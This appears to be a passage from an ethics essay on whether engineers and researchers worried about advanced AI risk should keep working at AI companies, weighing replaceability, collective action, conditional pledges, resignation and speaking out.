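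Coxon and Carlsmith may both have decided correctly, because their jobs were so different. Coxon helped make models more capable, which is the work that a person worried about superintelligence has most reason to refuse. Carlsmith was going to help decide how models should behave. Coxon's criticism still applies partly to him, since a better-behaved product makes it easier for a company to continue the race.

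### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Marcus might reply that the company would replace him within a month, so quitting would prevent far fewer than 80 deaths in expectation. For Nadia, replaceability is a straightforward reason to expect switching to achieve less. It is a weaker excuse for Marcus, because what he does matters as well as the difference it makes. Todd made the same point with his hitman example.

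Replaceability can still affect what Marcus ought to do. If leaving changed nothing, he would be making a sacrifice only to avoid taking part in the wrong himself. We might think he should leave anyway when the wrong is serious and certain, as in a shooting, but this is less obvious when his part is small and the harm is only a risk. His excuse for staying is even stronger if leaving would make things worse because his successor would be more reckless. The older chemist made roughly this argument to George, though Williams thought George could refuse even then.

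The facts may not support the excuse either. AI companies pay top researchers a great deal, which would make little sense if they thought the next applicant was just as good. An engineer who negotiates his salary on the basis that he is exceptional can't easily justify his work by saying that anyone could do it. The forum discussion of Ord's work also gives reason to doubt the excuse, since his critic assumed that someone else would soon have done the work, but nobody had.

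The harm one person could prevent by leaving also differs from his share of the harm the group does. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 800 million. Divided equally among, say, 10,000 people building the most advanced systems, that is 80,000 deaths each. Marcus couldn't prevent 80,000 deaths by quitting, because the others would continue. But if that excused him, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible for the risk they create together.

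Companies make the same argument when they say that a less careful rival would take their place. Carlsmith thinks that only this kind of argument could justify developing superintelligence now, and that it can be a bad one. In principle, the companies could solve the problem by agreeing that nobody will build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely, and governments could enforce the agreement. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors say they would continue regardless. But someone who justifies staying at a company by the lack of an agreement should at least want one, and should not help the company lobby against it.

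### Acting together

Replaceability is a much weaker excuse for a group, because a company that can replace one engineer would struggle if 200 left in the same week. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Workers have also organised over military uses of AI. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) describes how British staff at Google DeepMind decided to form a union, partly because they feared that their employer was supplying AI tools to armed forces. A month earlier, over 600 Google employees had written to the company's chief executive to demand that he refuse classified military work.

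Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that some AI workers can be considered geopolitical actors, because governments often rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them. But these workers are hard to organise. According to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*, they often identify with management, believe in the company's mission and enjoy pay that other workers envy. The article suggests that their ideals can also help, since people who joined a company to benefit society may rebel when it does something else.

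Sterri and Skjelbred put their hopes in a different group, people who lose their jobs to AI. They think humanity may need an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced AI, and that rapid job losses might lead to one but fear of extinction will not. Job losses would give unions, small businesses and other groups that ignore arguments about superintelligence an immediate reason to act, and these groups could pressure governments in many countries at once.

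Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal is uncomfortable because it assumes that workers must suffer before they will mobilise. They suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments or violence. They defend the suggestion partly by pointing out that we usually let firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

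That defence is weak for people who plan to halt the technology before most of those benefits arrive. Accepting job losses as a side effect of progress is also different from seeking them because angry people are politically useful. Marcus can't use the proposal to justify his job, because simply going to work doesn't make him part of the coordinated movement Sterri and Skjelbred imagine, in which some people speed up automation while others build a coalition for a ban.

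Employees of AI companies could act without making anyone unemployed. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum discussion about quitting, one participant argued that worried staff should stay so that many of them could press for a pause when the time came. Another replied that the time had already come and suggested a strike. The first participant thought a strike would only get people fired, though it might achieve something in a year or two.

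A conditional pledge would avoid some of this problem. Marcus could promise to stop work on more powerful models if 200 of his colleagues, and similar numbers at rival companies, promised the same. He would lose little unless enough people joined, and if they did, his company could not simply replace them or complain that only its rivals would benefit. But the longer researchers wait, the less pressure a threat to leave will put on companies, because companies will need human researchers less as AI systems do more of the research.

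### Leaving, speaking out and working for change inside

People who doubt what their company is doing can leave, speak publicly or try to change it from inside, and they can often combine these. Coxon resigned and spoke publicly, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. The posts probably had more effect than the loss of one researcher, but partly because he had resigned. The next person to resign may get less attention, so someone who expects to influence the public by leaving should not count on a similar response.

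Hubinger and Marks spoke out without leaving their jobs. They took a risk, but they kept their access to the company's research and their influence over it. A duty to speak out is easier to defend than a duty to resign, at least for people who know something important that the public doesn't. It requires them to be honest about the danger, but not to publish every company secret. Speaking out also gives the public and its representatives a chance to decide for themselves, which Coxon thought they should have had from the start.

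Staying at a company to change it is the hardest choice to assess because it is the most comfortable. Someone who stays for this reason should be able to name decisions they might change, and say in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith partly does this. He says he would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave, and he hopes that if the job proves to be a mistake, he will admit it and go. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

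Marcus is an ordinary engineer with no say over what the company builds, so the hope of influencing it from inside is a weak reason to stay. He might be able to move to the security team without changing employer. That would end his direct contribution to more powerful models, and he could do some good there. If the company offered him only pretraining work, and he believed that it was making a catastrophe more likely, he should leave. He could then do almost anything harmless, because a duty to stop contributing to the danger doesn't include a duty to spend his life reducing it.

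Nadia would face the same questions if an AI company offered her a job. The high salary that seemed to weaken her excuse for refusing would come from a business that may be increasing the risk she wants to reduce. If the work would do more harm than good, she has no duty to take it, however well it pays, and probably has a duty to turn it down.
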